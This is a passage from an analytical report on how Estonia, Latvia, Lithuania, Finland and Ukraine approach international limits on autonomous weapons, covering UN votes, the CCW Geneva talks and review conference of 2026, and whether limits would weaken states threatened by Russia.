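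Both the 2024 and the 2025 resolutions noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument. Only the 2024 resolution created a forum outside the CCW, and that was the year the Baltic states and Ukraine abstained. This suggests that they objected more to moving the talks than to the idea of limits.

Other states made the same objection openly. Before the committee voted in November 2023, Russia's delegate called the Geneva group "the only and best forum" and said the sponsors wanted to undermine it, according to the meeting record of the UN General Assembly (2023). The American delegate supported the resolution but warned that the United States would not accept a parallel process, and said it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument. Iran abstained, partly because the draft did not define the weapons and because Iran wanted the Geneva group to concentrate on the CCW's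 own members.

Besides objecting to the forum, Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators and that existing humanitarian law needed no update for them. He opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. A year later Russia again voted against the resolution, and voted separately against ten of its paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

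The Baltic states and Ukraine have a veto in the CCW, since all five frontline states are parties to it. This may explain why states threatened by Russia prefer the one forum where Russia has a veto too. In New York, a majority could start negotiations on a treaty that these states did not want and that Russia would not join. They would then have to either sign rules that did not bind their enemy or explain to most of their allies why they had refused.

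Creutz's broader explanation is that the abstaining states on NATO's eastern flank probably wanted to keep all options open for responding to Russia. Keeping the talks in Geneva would be one way to do that, so her explanation is compatible with an objection to the forum. But it does not by itself explain why the Baltic states, Romania and Ukraine stopped abstaining in 2025, when Russia was no less of a threat.

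The comparison is not conclusive. The 2025 text was milder overall, so a government that disliked limits could vote for it without giving up much. The sponsors had also changed the passage on the Secretary-General's appeals, from a call to "urgently conclude" negotiations in 2024 to a call only to commence them in 2025. Once the United States had switched to voting with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, European governments may also have wanted to show that they still supported the UN process.

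Poland, by contrast, abstained in 2025 even though the New York consultations had been dropped. In March 2023 it had joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain in proposing draft articles to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. A government that prefers to clarify existing law has reason to be wary of any text that points towards new rules, wherever states discuss them. The Baltic states and Ukraine were not listed as sponsors of the draft articles.

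### What they have said in Geneva

In 2018 Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper on how to categorise autonomous weapons to the Geneva group. By May 2026 their public positions had diverged. Creutz reported that Estonia objected to a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Finland supported the two-tier approach but had taken no clear position on a treaty.

Estonia's objection is consistent with its probable yes vote in 2025. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and that one mentioned an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a political declaration. Estonia could support work on such an instrument and still oppose making it binding. Its defence ministry also wants a human to make the final decision on lethal force, so Estonia accepts as national policy a limit that it does not want a treaty to impose.

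All five governments have endorsed the US-led political declaration on military AI, which has no legal force. Estonia seems willing to accept political commitments but not legally binding rules. Finland has told the UN that it would accept either, and it is less clear what Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine would accept.

The clearest difference among the five came in September 2025, when Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries, including Finland and the other Nordic states. According to Automated Decision Research, the countries called the rolling text, the Geneva group's draft, "a sufficient basis" for negotiations and said they were ready to move ahead. They wanted to negotiate "within the CCW" and did not specify that the result had to be a treaty, both of which suited Finland.

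Support grew over the following year. A working paper with the same content had 44 sponsors in November 2025, and by the end of that year 46 states had backed negotiations based on the draft. Another 26 did so in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African parties to the convention. Four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

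Campaigners also publish larger numbers, which measure different things:

- 130 states have at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument.
- 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one midway through the November 2026 conference.
- 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft, and some of them had not explicitly supported a treaty.

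Finland belongs to the group of 76, but this does not show that it wants binding rules. The 98 states may not all support them either. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* presents them all as supporters, whereas Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Finland says it would accept a treaty but does not insist on one, so it could reasonably count as open. It is unclear whether Ukraine is included in these counts.

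Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Ukraine have not been very active in the formal discussions. At the March 2026 session, 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group, 26 of them at least five times. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. The 26 included Norway and Sweden but none of the five states.

The four EU members may leave some of the talking to the EU, which takes part as an observer, and small foreign ministries have few disarmament experts. Ukraine's low profile is more surprising, because it knows more than almost any other state about how these weapons behave under jamming, and the draft rules on control, target types and loss of contact would affect its forces directly. Its diplomats may have more urgent work during the war, or the government may prefer not to describe its weapons in front of Russia.

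### What the experts' report left out

The Geneva group's final report, adopted in September 2026, was the starting point for the November conference. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group kept the characterization of autonomous weapons, the statement that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

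Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

These cuts left the agreed text weaker than Finland's proposal that autonomous weapons must behave predictably. But the cut on design and development leaves governments freer to build such weapons as long as they use them lawfully, which suits any state with an ambitious development programme, including the five frontline states. Human Rights Watch names only Russia and the United States as having weakened the text, and nothing suggests that the frontline states helped them.

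### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so the CCW parties had to decide at their review conference whether and how to continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October that the parties negotiate a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention and binds the states that accept it. The seven wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. They wanted negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September and did not propose any particular prohibitions.

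Three of the seven are EU members, but none is a frontline state. Unlike some of Russia's other neighbours, Norway, a NATO member, called that month for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations".

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower plan. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. About a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline, but a clear majority backed his plan early in the conference.

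Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, 16 November, which left less time to discuss the substance. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observer organisations, including the EU, speak.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account of the following days. It appeared in Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. News agencies and the Swiss hosts confirm the outcome but describe it more favorably. The table shows the main changes to the mandate.

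| When | What the draft mandate said |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
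| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Treaty supporters made most of these concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. By two in the morning they had given up the promise of a binding result. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The parties then dropped both terms and adopted the rest.

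The loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the CCW text will probably matter more than the choice of the verb "elaborate". In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But that mandate named a convention as its goal, while the CCW parties agreed only on an instrument and removed the one phrase that said what it would contain.

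The Geneva group now has until 2028 to draft the instrument and will then recommend whether to make it binding. The parties must accept that recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty at that point as well. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reported that any rules drafted by then may be voluntary.

Reactions to the compromise differed mainly over what had been possible. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but told reporters the glass was also half empty, ABC News reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute,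 which campaigns for a treaty, called it an empty agreement.

The compromise spares Finland and other frontline states a difficult choice. Estonia has no draft treaty to reject, and Ukraine can continue to develop its drones without new international rules. Any of the five could have blocked a stronger mandate, but none needed to, because Russia and the United States did so first. The five states' silence at the conference is therefore weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

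Treaty supporters may now look beyond the CCW. Løvold concluded that serious states would have to pursue rules elsewhere, and Creutz had already suggested that governments should value new approaches outside the UN if the Geneva process failed. She refers readers to Thomas Linsenmaier's *Contesting LAWS*, which studies how the Nordic and Baltic states have positioned themselves in the debate, for the risks of changing forum.

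The 2024 vote is the best guide to how the Baltic states and Ukraine would respond to a treaty conference in New York. They abstained even though the General Assembly resolution only called for consultations there. A treaty conference would require a much greater commitment, and they would have to decide whether to attend knowing that Russia would probably stay away.

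## Would limits on autonomy leave a threatened state weaker?

Limits on autonomous weapons would weaken a threatened state only if they took away weapons it could use effectively and lawfully. The limits governments have drafted in Geneva would take away few such weapons. A ban on all autonomous weapons, or a rule that a person must approve every attack, would take away many more, so an argument that works against one of these proposals may not work against another.

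### The case against limits

The case has four steps:

1. Autonomy lets a small army do more with few people.
2. Autonomous weapons keep working when jamming cuts the link to their operators.
3. Russia would reject limits or ignore them.
4. A treaty would therefore bind only the defender.

Creutz reports the first two steps as part of the usual military argument for autonomy. Tõnis Idarand, who had worked for the Estonian foreign ministry since 1993, made an Estonian version of the wider case in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a paper for the Tallinn think tank ICDS. He wrote that skilful use of new technology could give smaller armies "a significant advantage" over much larger forces, as Ukraine had shown. He feared that public campaigns and new rules would slow down democracies while less responsible adversaries moved ahead. He also argued that existing law was sufficient, that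 nobody could reliably verify compliance with a treaty, and that the debate was already affecting Estonian companies. He preferred codes of conduct, better legal reviews of new weapons, and common standards within NATO and the EU.

One of his objections is now outdated. He thought states should define autonomous weapons before regulating them and did not expect the Geneva group to agree on a definition soon, but the group settled on a working characterization in September 2026. His doubt that states would agree on binding rules has proved more accurate.

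The Estonian government has kept to his main conclusion. The defence ministry's 2025 AI strategy also presents AI as a way to offset Russia's size, and in May 2026 Creutz listed Estonia among the opponents of a treaty.

### Does autonomy make up for small numbers?

Autonomy can reduce the number of trained pilots an army needs, but it still needs people to hold ground, repair equipment and search buildings. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* points out that Ukraine has continued to mobilise soldiers despite its wide use of uncrewed systems. This is weak evidence of how many people autonomy would save, because most of those systems had human pilots and Ukraine might have needed even more soldiers without them.

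Cheap autonomous weapons also help a large attacker, which is a more serious problem for the first step. In an invented example, the attacker has twice as many drone pilots as the defender and five times as many drones. As long as every drone needs its own pilot, the attacker can have only twice as many in the air, but its advantage could grow to five to one if the drones can find their own targets.

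Autonomy therefore helps a defender most when drones are easier to get than pilots. Ukraine, which built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, may be in that position. Estonia would depend much more on its stockpiles and its allies' factories.

Idarand's argument about smaller armies also depends on those armies staying ahead. Russia had a drone with terminal guidance in serial production by 2025, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly needed no pilot. This gives Ukraine and its neighbours good reason to want limits on Russia, but not to accept limits that Russia rejects.

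### Would limits stop weapons from working under jamming?

The second step counts only against proposals stricter than the Geneva drafts, which do not require a radio link throughout an attack. In September 2026 Austria's delegate told the other CCW parties that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. If a treaty defined human control as the ability to stop a drone until it hits, an army could not use autonomous drones wherever the enemy might cut the link. The army could still use them there if the treaty defined control as setting narrow limits before launch.

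Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. A pilot can steer one through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio interference does not affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Software has weaknesses of its own. The article on European defence warns that an enemy can feed a system false signals or corrupt its training data. A piloted drone that loses its link will often crash without hitting anything, but an autonomous drone that mistakes one object for another may attack the wrong target, perhaps a friendly vehicle.

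Autonomy may still be a good choice, since a drone that does not work under jamming is no help to a defender. But a defender has its own reasons to test autonomous weapons and restrict where they operate, and many of the limits in the Geneva drafts would require little more than that.

### What if Russia did not comply?

Russia has continued to openly reject new limits. In September 2026 its delegate said that states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control. Russia therefore seems more likely to stay out of a treaty than to join it and cheat.

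Idarand was also concerned about cheating. He argued that a binding agreement would need credible verification, which is very hard because the same weapon may work with or without a pilot. He is right about the difficulty, but much of existing humanitarian law would not meet his standard. Estonia sees value in the rules protecting prisoners and hospitals, even though no inspectors accompany armies to check that they comply.

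An opponent of limits could answer that an army loses little by sparing prisoners when its enemy does not, but could lose a battle by giving up a useful weapon. This is a good answer for some weapons but not for others. The table compares two weapons. "Tanks" means a well-tested drone that searches a set area for tanks, and "people" means a drone that attacks anyone it finds. The scores, which are invented, measure the defender's security, and higher is better.

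| | Russia holds back | Russia uses the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds back | tanks 10, people 10 | tanks 4, people 4 |
| Defender uses the weapon | tanks 12, people 8 | tanks 6, people 2 |

Each score starts at 10, and Russian use subtracts 6 points. The defender gains 3 points from using either weapon. Its own mistakes subtract 1 point with the tank drone and 5 with the drone that attacks people, because that drone kills more of the defender's civilians and soldiers and reduces its support abroad.

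The defender is 2 points better off using the tank drone, whatever Russia does. But it gets 10 points if both sides hold back and only 6 if both use the drone, so restraint benefits the defender only if Russia holds back in return. The defender is 2 points better off without the drone that attacks people, even if Russia uses it, so a Russian breach is no reason to adopt it.

The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *g* be the military gain, *c* the damage from mistakes and lost support, and *h* the harm from Russian use. If *c* is larger than *g*, restraint is the better choice whatever Russia does. If *g* is larger, a treaty is still worth joining when *p* × *h* is greater than *g* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that the treaty makes Russia hold back. For the tank drone, *p* must be above 2/6, or one third. If the military gain were 6 points instead of 3, *p* would have to be above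 5/6. A government that sees almost no chance of Russian compliance should therefore refuse to give up the tank drone.

The table treats the defender's choice as final, but the defender could change it later. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may already have most of what it needs to attack by itself, as Ukraine's ZIR add-on shows. A defender could keep such drones and change their software if Russia broke an agreement. That would shorten the time during which only the defender was restricted. But Russia could switch just as easily, and a mode the defender had never practised would be more likely to fail when first needed.

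A treaty might not legally bind a defender in a war against a state that has not joined it. Under Article 7 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a state that has accepted a protocol must follow it towards other states that have accepted it, but towards an outsider only if the outsider also accepts and applies it. If Estonia joined a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol's rules on use would normally not apply in a war between them. General humanitarian law would still apply.

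A treaty negotiated outside the CCW might have no such exception. Governments can leave treaties, and ThePrint reports that several European states left the mine ban over Russian threats. But withdrawal usually takes months and may not take effect during a war. Either kind of treaty could also leave an army unprepared, because it cannot suddenly make good use of a weapon it has not bought or trained with.

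Waiting also carries risks. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva group, told Reuters that governments risked being "overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Creutz, citing the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, sees a widening gap between regulation and reality. In November 2026, activists said drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News. Russia may be even less willing to accept limits once its army depends on such weapons. This gives a frontline state a reason to support talks that include Russia, even if the state would not sign a treaty without Russia.

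### Is existing law enough?

According to Idarand, Estonia holds that humanitarian law is comprehensive enough to cover new weapons. He notes that the law already guides states on cyber operations, which did not exist when governments wrote its main principles.

Supporters of limits can use the same point. If existing law already binds Estonia, new rules that spell out what it requires should place little extra burden on Estonia. They could also help, because states may interpret general principles differently. Austria's delegate warned in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Allies fighting together in the Baltic region would benefit in practice from knowing that they may all use the same weapon in the same way.

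But this reply works only for modest rules. A treaty that restates existing law would hardly weaken a defender, but it would also add little protection against Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that a treaty needs prohibitions beyond those in existing law, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

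The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Software may be unable to tell that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also warns that the weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A defender has another reason to care, because enemy soldiers are less likely to surrender if they think a drone will kill them anyway.

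The proposed ban would put a defender at a military disadvantage. A defender may have to stop infantry advancing on foot under heavy jamming, and an autonomous weapon could do this when no pilot can. A drone that only follows a person its pilot has selected would probably remain allowed, because it is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterization. The army would lose the ability to attack people no one had selected, and mistakes are most likely in those attacks.

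Idarand supports legal reviews of new weapons but acknowledges that not every country has the money and technical skill they require. The reviews are a burden for a small defence ministry. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how states can meet their legal duties when they buy weapons. At that stage they can carry out the legal review and specify what the operator must be able to do. The UN's disarmament research institute has also prepared a manual with realistic scenarios and legal questions, so a small country does not have to start from nothing.

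Some limits would strengthen a small buyer's position. According to the ICRC, the draft report of July 2026 required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their workings to be traceable and explainable. The final version dropped these terms. Estonia has few specialists who can examine a supplier's software, so a rule making every manufacturer show how its weapon behaves could have saved the country work.

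Small states also depend on international law more than large ones, because they have less power to enforce their claims themselves. Ukraine's appeals for weapons and for the prosecution of Russian crimes are stronger if its own forces obey the law. However, a government can reject a new treaty and still follow existing law. Refusing to sign would therefore probably do Ukraine or Estonia limited harm, much less than Ukraine would suffer if one of its drones killed a busload of civilians.

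### Would limits harm Estonian industry?

Idarand's economic argument is that proposed rules can hurt companies before any treaty exists. Estonian firms work on ground robots, loitering munitions and drone swarms, all of which use some autonomy. If the public comes to see these products as "killer robots", banks may refuse loans, engineers may refuse to work on them and foreign partners may withdraw. He cites Google, which left a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. He also expected EU funding rules to affect which projects Estonian companies could join.

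The concern is reasonable for a small country whose defence companies earn two-thirds of their revenue from exports. But Idarand also wrote that no Estonian military robotics company was then developing anything that would qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon. At that time, a narrow ban would have prohibited few Estonian products, and most of the harm would have come from uncertainty about what it covered. Clear rules could reduce that uncertainty, as Finland has argued at the UN.

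One of Idarand's own examples suggests that restraint can be good for business. Milrem Robotics adopted a policy against developing any system that can fire a weapon without "Meaningful Human Control". The peace organisation PAX ranked the company highly responsible in a survey of fifty arms producers, and Idarand says the policy brought it good publicity. This is limited evidence, because the policy's key term is vague and a good ranking does not necessarily win contracts. Since 2022, buyers have also had more reason to ask whether a weapon works under Russian jamming.

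The Estonian public appears to want regulation more than a ban. In the late 2021 survey that Idarand discusses, 60% of respondents accepted armed ground robots under strict regulations, and only 20% wanted to ban them. Yet 85% did not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants, and 77% did not believe governments would agree on the issue. Idarand warns that such answers depend on how pollsters word the question. People become less opposed to autonomous weapons when a question mentions protecting friendly troops or a threat from another country.

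### Three weapons under the Geneva draft

The effect of limits on a defender is easier to judge for particular weapons. The table applies the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS to three cases. The final report of September 2026 dropped several of the draft's requirements, so it would probably not forbid anything the draft allowed.

| Weapon | Autonomous weapon under the draft? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
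| A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator chose | probably not | yes, under existing law |
| A drone released to find any vehicle in an area | yes | no in most places, but yes with narrower orders |
| An automatic gun against incoming drones | yes | yes, with some conditions |

If the operator has identified and selected the vehicle and software carries out only the last part of the attack, the drone probably falls outside the draft. If the same drone also had a mode for finding targets by itself, then on the chair's reading it might count as autonomous even when its operator chose the target.

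That would not make it illegal. The army would be expected to review the drone, test it and train its crews, as a careful army would do anyway. Existing law also applies to the operator's decision. If a truck is approaching a crowded bus stop and the operator expects to lose the link before impact, the truck's status as a lawful target may not be enough to justify the attack.

The drone that looks for any vehicle is an autonomous weapon under the draft. Its crew has set the type of target, but the draft states that setting such parameters does not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. "Any vehicle" includes tractors and ambulances. The draft prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and it calls on states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. Where civilians still drive, existing law would also prohibit the attack, so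 a treaty would not stop the defender from doing anything it could otherwise lawfully do.

Narrower orders could make the attack acceptable. The crew might restrict the drone to one attack on tanks, within an area of 25 square kilometres and a period of 30 minutes, and set it to destroy itself if it finds none. The draft sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks. It also says only that states "should" ensure such measures, whereas it prohibits indiscriminate weapons outright.

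Much then depends on how many civilians are present. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software recognises 90% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. In an area with 10 enemy and 450 civilian vehicles, it would on average mark 9 enemy and 9 civilian vehicles as targets. If most people had left and only 10 civilian vehicles remained, it would still mark 9 enemy vehicles but only 0.2 civilian ones. The Baltic states plan to defend all their territory from the first day of a war, when many civilians would still be on the roads, so they would probably have fewer places to use such a drone safely than Ukraine has along an established front.

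The ICRC's proposal to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature would make the rule stricter. To justify this, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary use before a weapon strikes it. A tank does not change its purpose in this way. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft had already removed this restriction. Restoring it would protect civilians, but it would also prevent a defender from using autonomous drones against ordinary vans that carry an army's supplies.

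In automatic mode, the gun detects, selects and fires at incoming drones by itself, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. It counts even though its targets carry no people, because the draft also covers weapons used only to destroy objects. Whether to include existing defensive systems was controversial in the talks, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The draft left open the possibility of excluding some types of system later.

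Limits that covered the gun would do little to weaken the defender. The gun protects a known place, the attack drones it shoots at are military objects, and an officer can switch it off. Idarand notes that dozens of countries have used comparable defensive weapons for decades, usually under human supervision, and he does not consider them the main legal problem.

Under the draft, states would limit the number of attacks an autonomous weapon carries out by itself. A low limit would defeat the purpose of the gun during a mass attack, but the draft sets no number, so a commander could let the gun fire for as long as a raid lasts. The commander would still have to keep friendly aircraft out of its field of fire and consider where shells and wreckage might land. A gun that protects a moving convoy would be harder to fit into the draft, which calls for a "defined perimeter" without specifying whether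 it may move.

The article on European defence discusses whether NATO and EU members should develop autonomous weapons only for defensive tasks such as stopping missiles. According to the article, this would probably make human control easier and win more public support, but it could leave forces without the means to attack when they need to. That is a serious drawback for a frontline state, which must also hit the artillery and supply trucks behind an invading force to defend itself. A defence-only rule that excluded those targets would weaken Estonia or Ukraine much more than the Geneva draft would.

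## Does the threat from Russia explain their positions?

The threat from Russia helps explain why these states are wary of binding limits, but it does not explain their votes at the UN. Creutz suggested that the Baltic states, Poland and Romania had abstained on autonomous weapons "probably" because they wanted to keep all options open against Russia. If that were the main reason, the states most exposed to Russia should have abstained most often and kept abstaining while the danger lasted, but they did neither.

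### Did the most threatened states abstain?

The table compares how threatened states voted on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. "Probably yes" means the state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

| State | Exposure to Russia | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | at war with Russia | abstained | probably yes |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | NATO members that border Russia | abstained | probably yes |
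| Poland | NATO member that borders Kaliningrad and Belarus | abstained | abstained |
| Romania | NATO member that borders Ukraine | abstained | probably yes |
| Finland | NATO member with a very long border with Russia | yes | probably yes |
| Norway | NATO member with a short Arctic border with Russia | yes | probably yes |
| Moldova | outside NATO, with Russian troops on its territory | yes | co-sponsor |
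| Armenia | outside NATO, with a Russian base and a hostile neighbour, Azerbaijan | yes | co-sponsor |

The threat from Russia alone cannot explain why Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained in 2024 but not in 2023 or 2025, because all four faced it in all three years. Ukraine is the clearest counterexample, since it had been resisting a full-scale invasion for 22 months in December 2023 and did not abstain. The Baltic states had also been willing to take a public position earlier in the war. In October 2022 they, Finland and Norway were among the 70 states behind a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee.

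Finland and Norway both border Russia, and both voted yes in 2024. But the length of a border may be a poor measure of danger. Finland has a large reserve army and room to retreat, and Norway's border with Russia is less than 200 km long. The Baltic states have much less room to retreat. Vilnius is only about 30 km from Belarus. A government that could lose its capital within days may want every weapon that could slow an attack.

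This would explain the difference between Finland and the Baltic states, but not Poland's position. Poland has far more soldiers than any of the Baltic states and more territory than all three together, yet it was the only EU member to abstain in 2025.

Moldova is also hard to reconcile with Creutz's explanation. It has a small army and no ally obliged to defend it, but it co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Being threatened may even give a weak state a reason to support limits. Moldova cannot build or buy many autonomous weapons, so it would give up little under a treaty and would gain if a stronger neighbour accepted one. Armenia may reason similarly, since Azerbaijan's drones destroyed much of its armour in the 2020 war. But Armenia is a weaker test of whether the Russian threat explains a state's position, because its main enemy has been Azerbaijan and Russia is formally its ally.

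Abstaining also did little to keep options open. The resolutions were not binding, so a yes vote in 2024 would not have required the Estonian army to give up any drones. Creutz's explanation fits Estonia's objection to a treaty much better, because a treaty could ban weapons.

### A preference for the Geneva talks

If governments abstained to keep the subject in the CCW, we would expect them to abstain only when a resolution moved part of the work elsewhere. The votes of the Baltic states, Ukraine and Romania are consistent with this. They abstained in 2024, when the Assembly set up consultations in New York, but not in 2025, when it sent the work back to Geneva.

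Lithuania has come close to stating this preference openly. In 2025 it told the First Committee that it looked forward to "concrete, balanced outcomes on LAWS within the CCW". It also said that autonomous weapons could help states defend their people with more precision and restraint, and that the task was "not to restrain innovation, but to restrain those who misuse it". Lithuania did not mention the 2024 abstention, but it both wanted to keep the talks in Geneva and was concerned about irresponsible states, obviously Russia above all.

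The votes on individual paragraphs give some further support. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings, lists them in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). In the 2024 plenary, between 9 and 12 states abstained on each of operative paragraphs 1, 2 and 6. Between 19 and 21 abstained on each of paragraphs 7 to 11, most of which probably dealt with the New York consultations. The list does not name the states that abstained, but many governments seem to have disliked the consultations in particular.

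A preference for Geneva and the threat from Russia together explain the abstentions better than either does alone. Poland still abstained in 2025. Finland and Norway also wanted negotiations within the CCW, but did not abstain over two days of talks in New York. The Baltic states and Ukraine must have cared more about the forum than the Nordic states did. The Russian threat is a plausible reason, since the Baltic states and Ukraine each have a veto in Geneva but not in New York.

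The October 2026 vote could help to show which mattered more. The resolution asked the CCW itself to move to negotiations, so a government that cared only about the forum could support it, but one that wanted no new limits had a reason to abstain. *Stop Killer Robots' 163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour. If the Baltic states were among the nine that abstained, Creutz's explanation will look stronger.

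### Washington, industry, tradition and staff

The Baltic states voted differently from the United States on autonomous weapons in both 2024 and 2025. They also did not oppose the broader 2025 resolution on military AI, which the United States and Russia both voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Ukraine did side with the United States on another text that year, a resolution on transparency in outer space. Only those two countries and Israel voted against it, the United Nations reported. But the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) shows that Russia and China had submitted the resolution, so Ukraine may have been voting against Russia more than with the United States.

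American arguments could still have had some influence. In 2024 the United States explained its vote on autonomous weapons on behalf of a group of states, and in 2025 Britain spoke for a group. Some frontline states may have belonged to these groups. If the Baltic states joined the American statement in 2024, they shared some of its reasoning but still voted differently from the United States.

Defence industry interests also do not explain the votes well. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the states that abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI. France, Germany and Finland were too, and they voted yes. Estonia's robotics industry is much better known than Latvia's or Lithuania's, but all three countries voted the same way. Ukraine's drone industry grew throughout the period, so it cannot explain why Ukraine abstained just once, in the middle of it. Industry may matter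 more for Estonia's view of a treaty, since Idarand cited the effect on companies as an argument against new rules.

A tradition of disarmament is a better explanation for which states lead than for which abstain. Creutz mentions Austria's long tradition, and Austria has sponsored the resolutions. Norway hosted the conference that adopted the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and the signing of the cluster munitions ban in 2008, and it supports a strong mandate for rules on autonomous weapons. Finland fits less well, because it was the second-to-last EU member to join the mine ban and never joined the cluster munitions ban, yet it voted for the 2024 resolution. Lithuania had joined both bans but abstained.

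Some small countries were among the most active at the March 2026 session in Geneva, even though small foreign ministries might be expected to say little and follow larger partners. Automated Decision Research's list of the 26 most active countries includes Panama, which has fewer people than Finland, and Norway, which has about as many. Poland and Ukraine, which are much larger, are not on the list.

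The Baltic states can also explain their votes when they want to. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists individual explanations of vote on landmines from all three, and from Finland and Poland, but none from these five states on autonomous weapons. Their silence on this subject looks more like a choice than the result of a shortage of diplomats, though a shortage may limit how many technical meetings they attend.

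### Leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 is a better test of how these states respond to danger, because obeying it cost them a weapon. It bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012, and all five have now left:

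- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025
- Finland on 10 January 2026
- Poland on 20 February 2026

All of them gave Russia as a reason. In the autumn of 2025 they abstained on the annual UN resolution that supports the convention. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* summarised their explanations. The states cited defence needs, the "changing security environment" and Russia's war against Ukraine, and stressed their continued commitment to humanitarian law or to clearing mines. In the plenary vote, abstentions rose from 14 in 2024 to 19 in 2025.

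By then the Baltic states had stopped abstaining on autonomous weapons. In one UN session they declined to endorse an existing ban on a weapon they wanted, but did not object to a resolution about a possible future instrument. This suggests that the Russian threat affects their position most when a text would require them to give up something they plan to use.

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to withdraw from the convention, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The Lithuanian government argued that it could not give up an effective means of defence while Russia was using such weapons in Ukraine. The human rights organisation Amnesty International said in *Finland* that the Finnish decision on mines, coming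 after Lithuania's exit, "goes against decades of progress".

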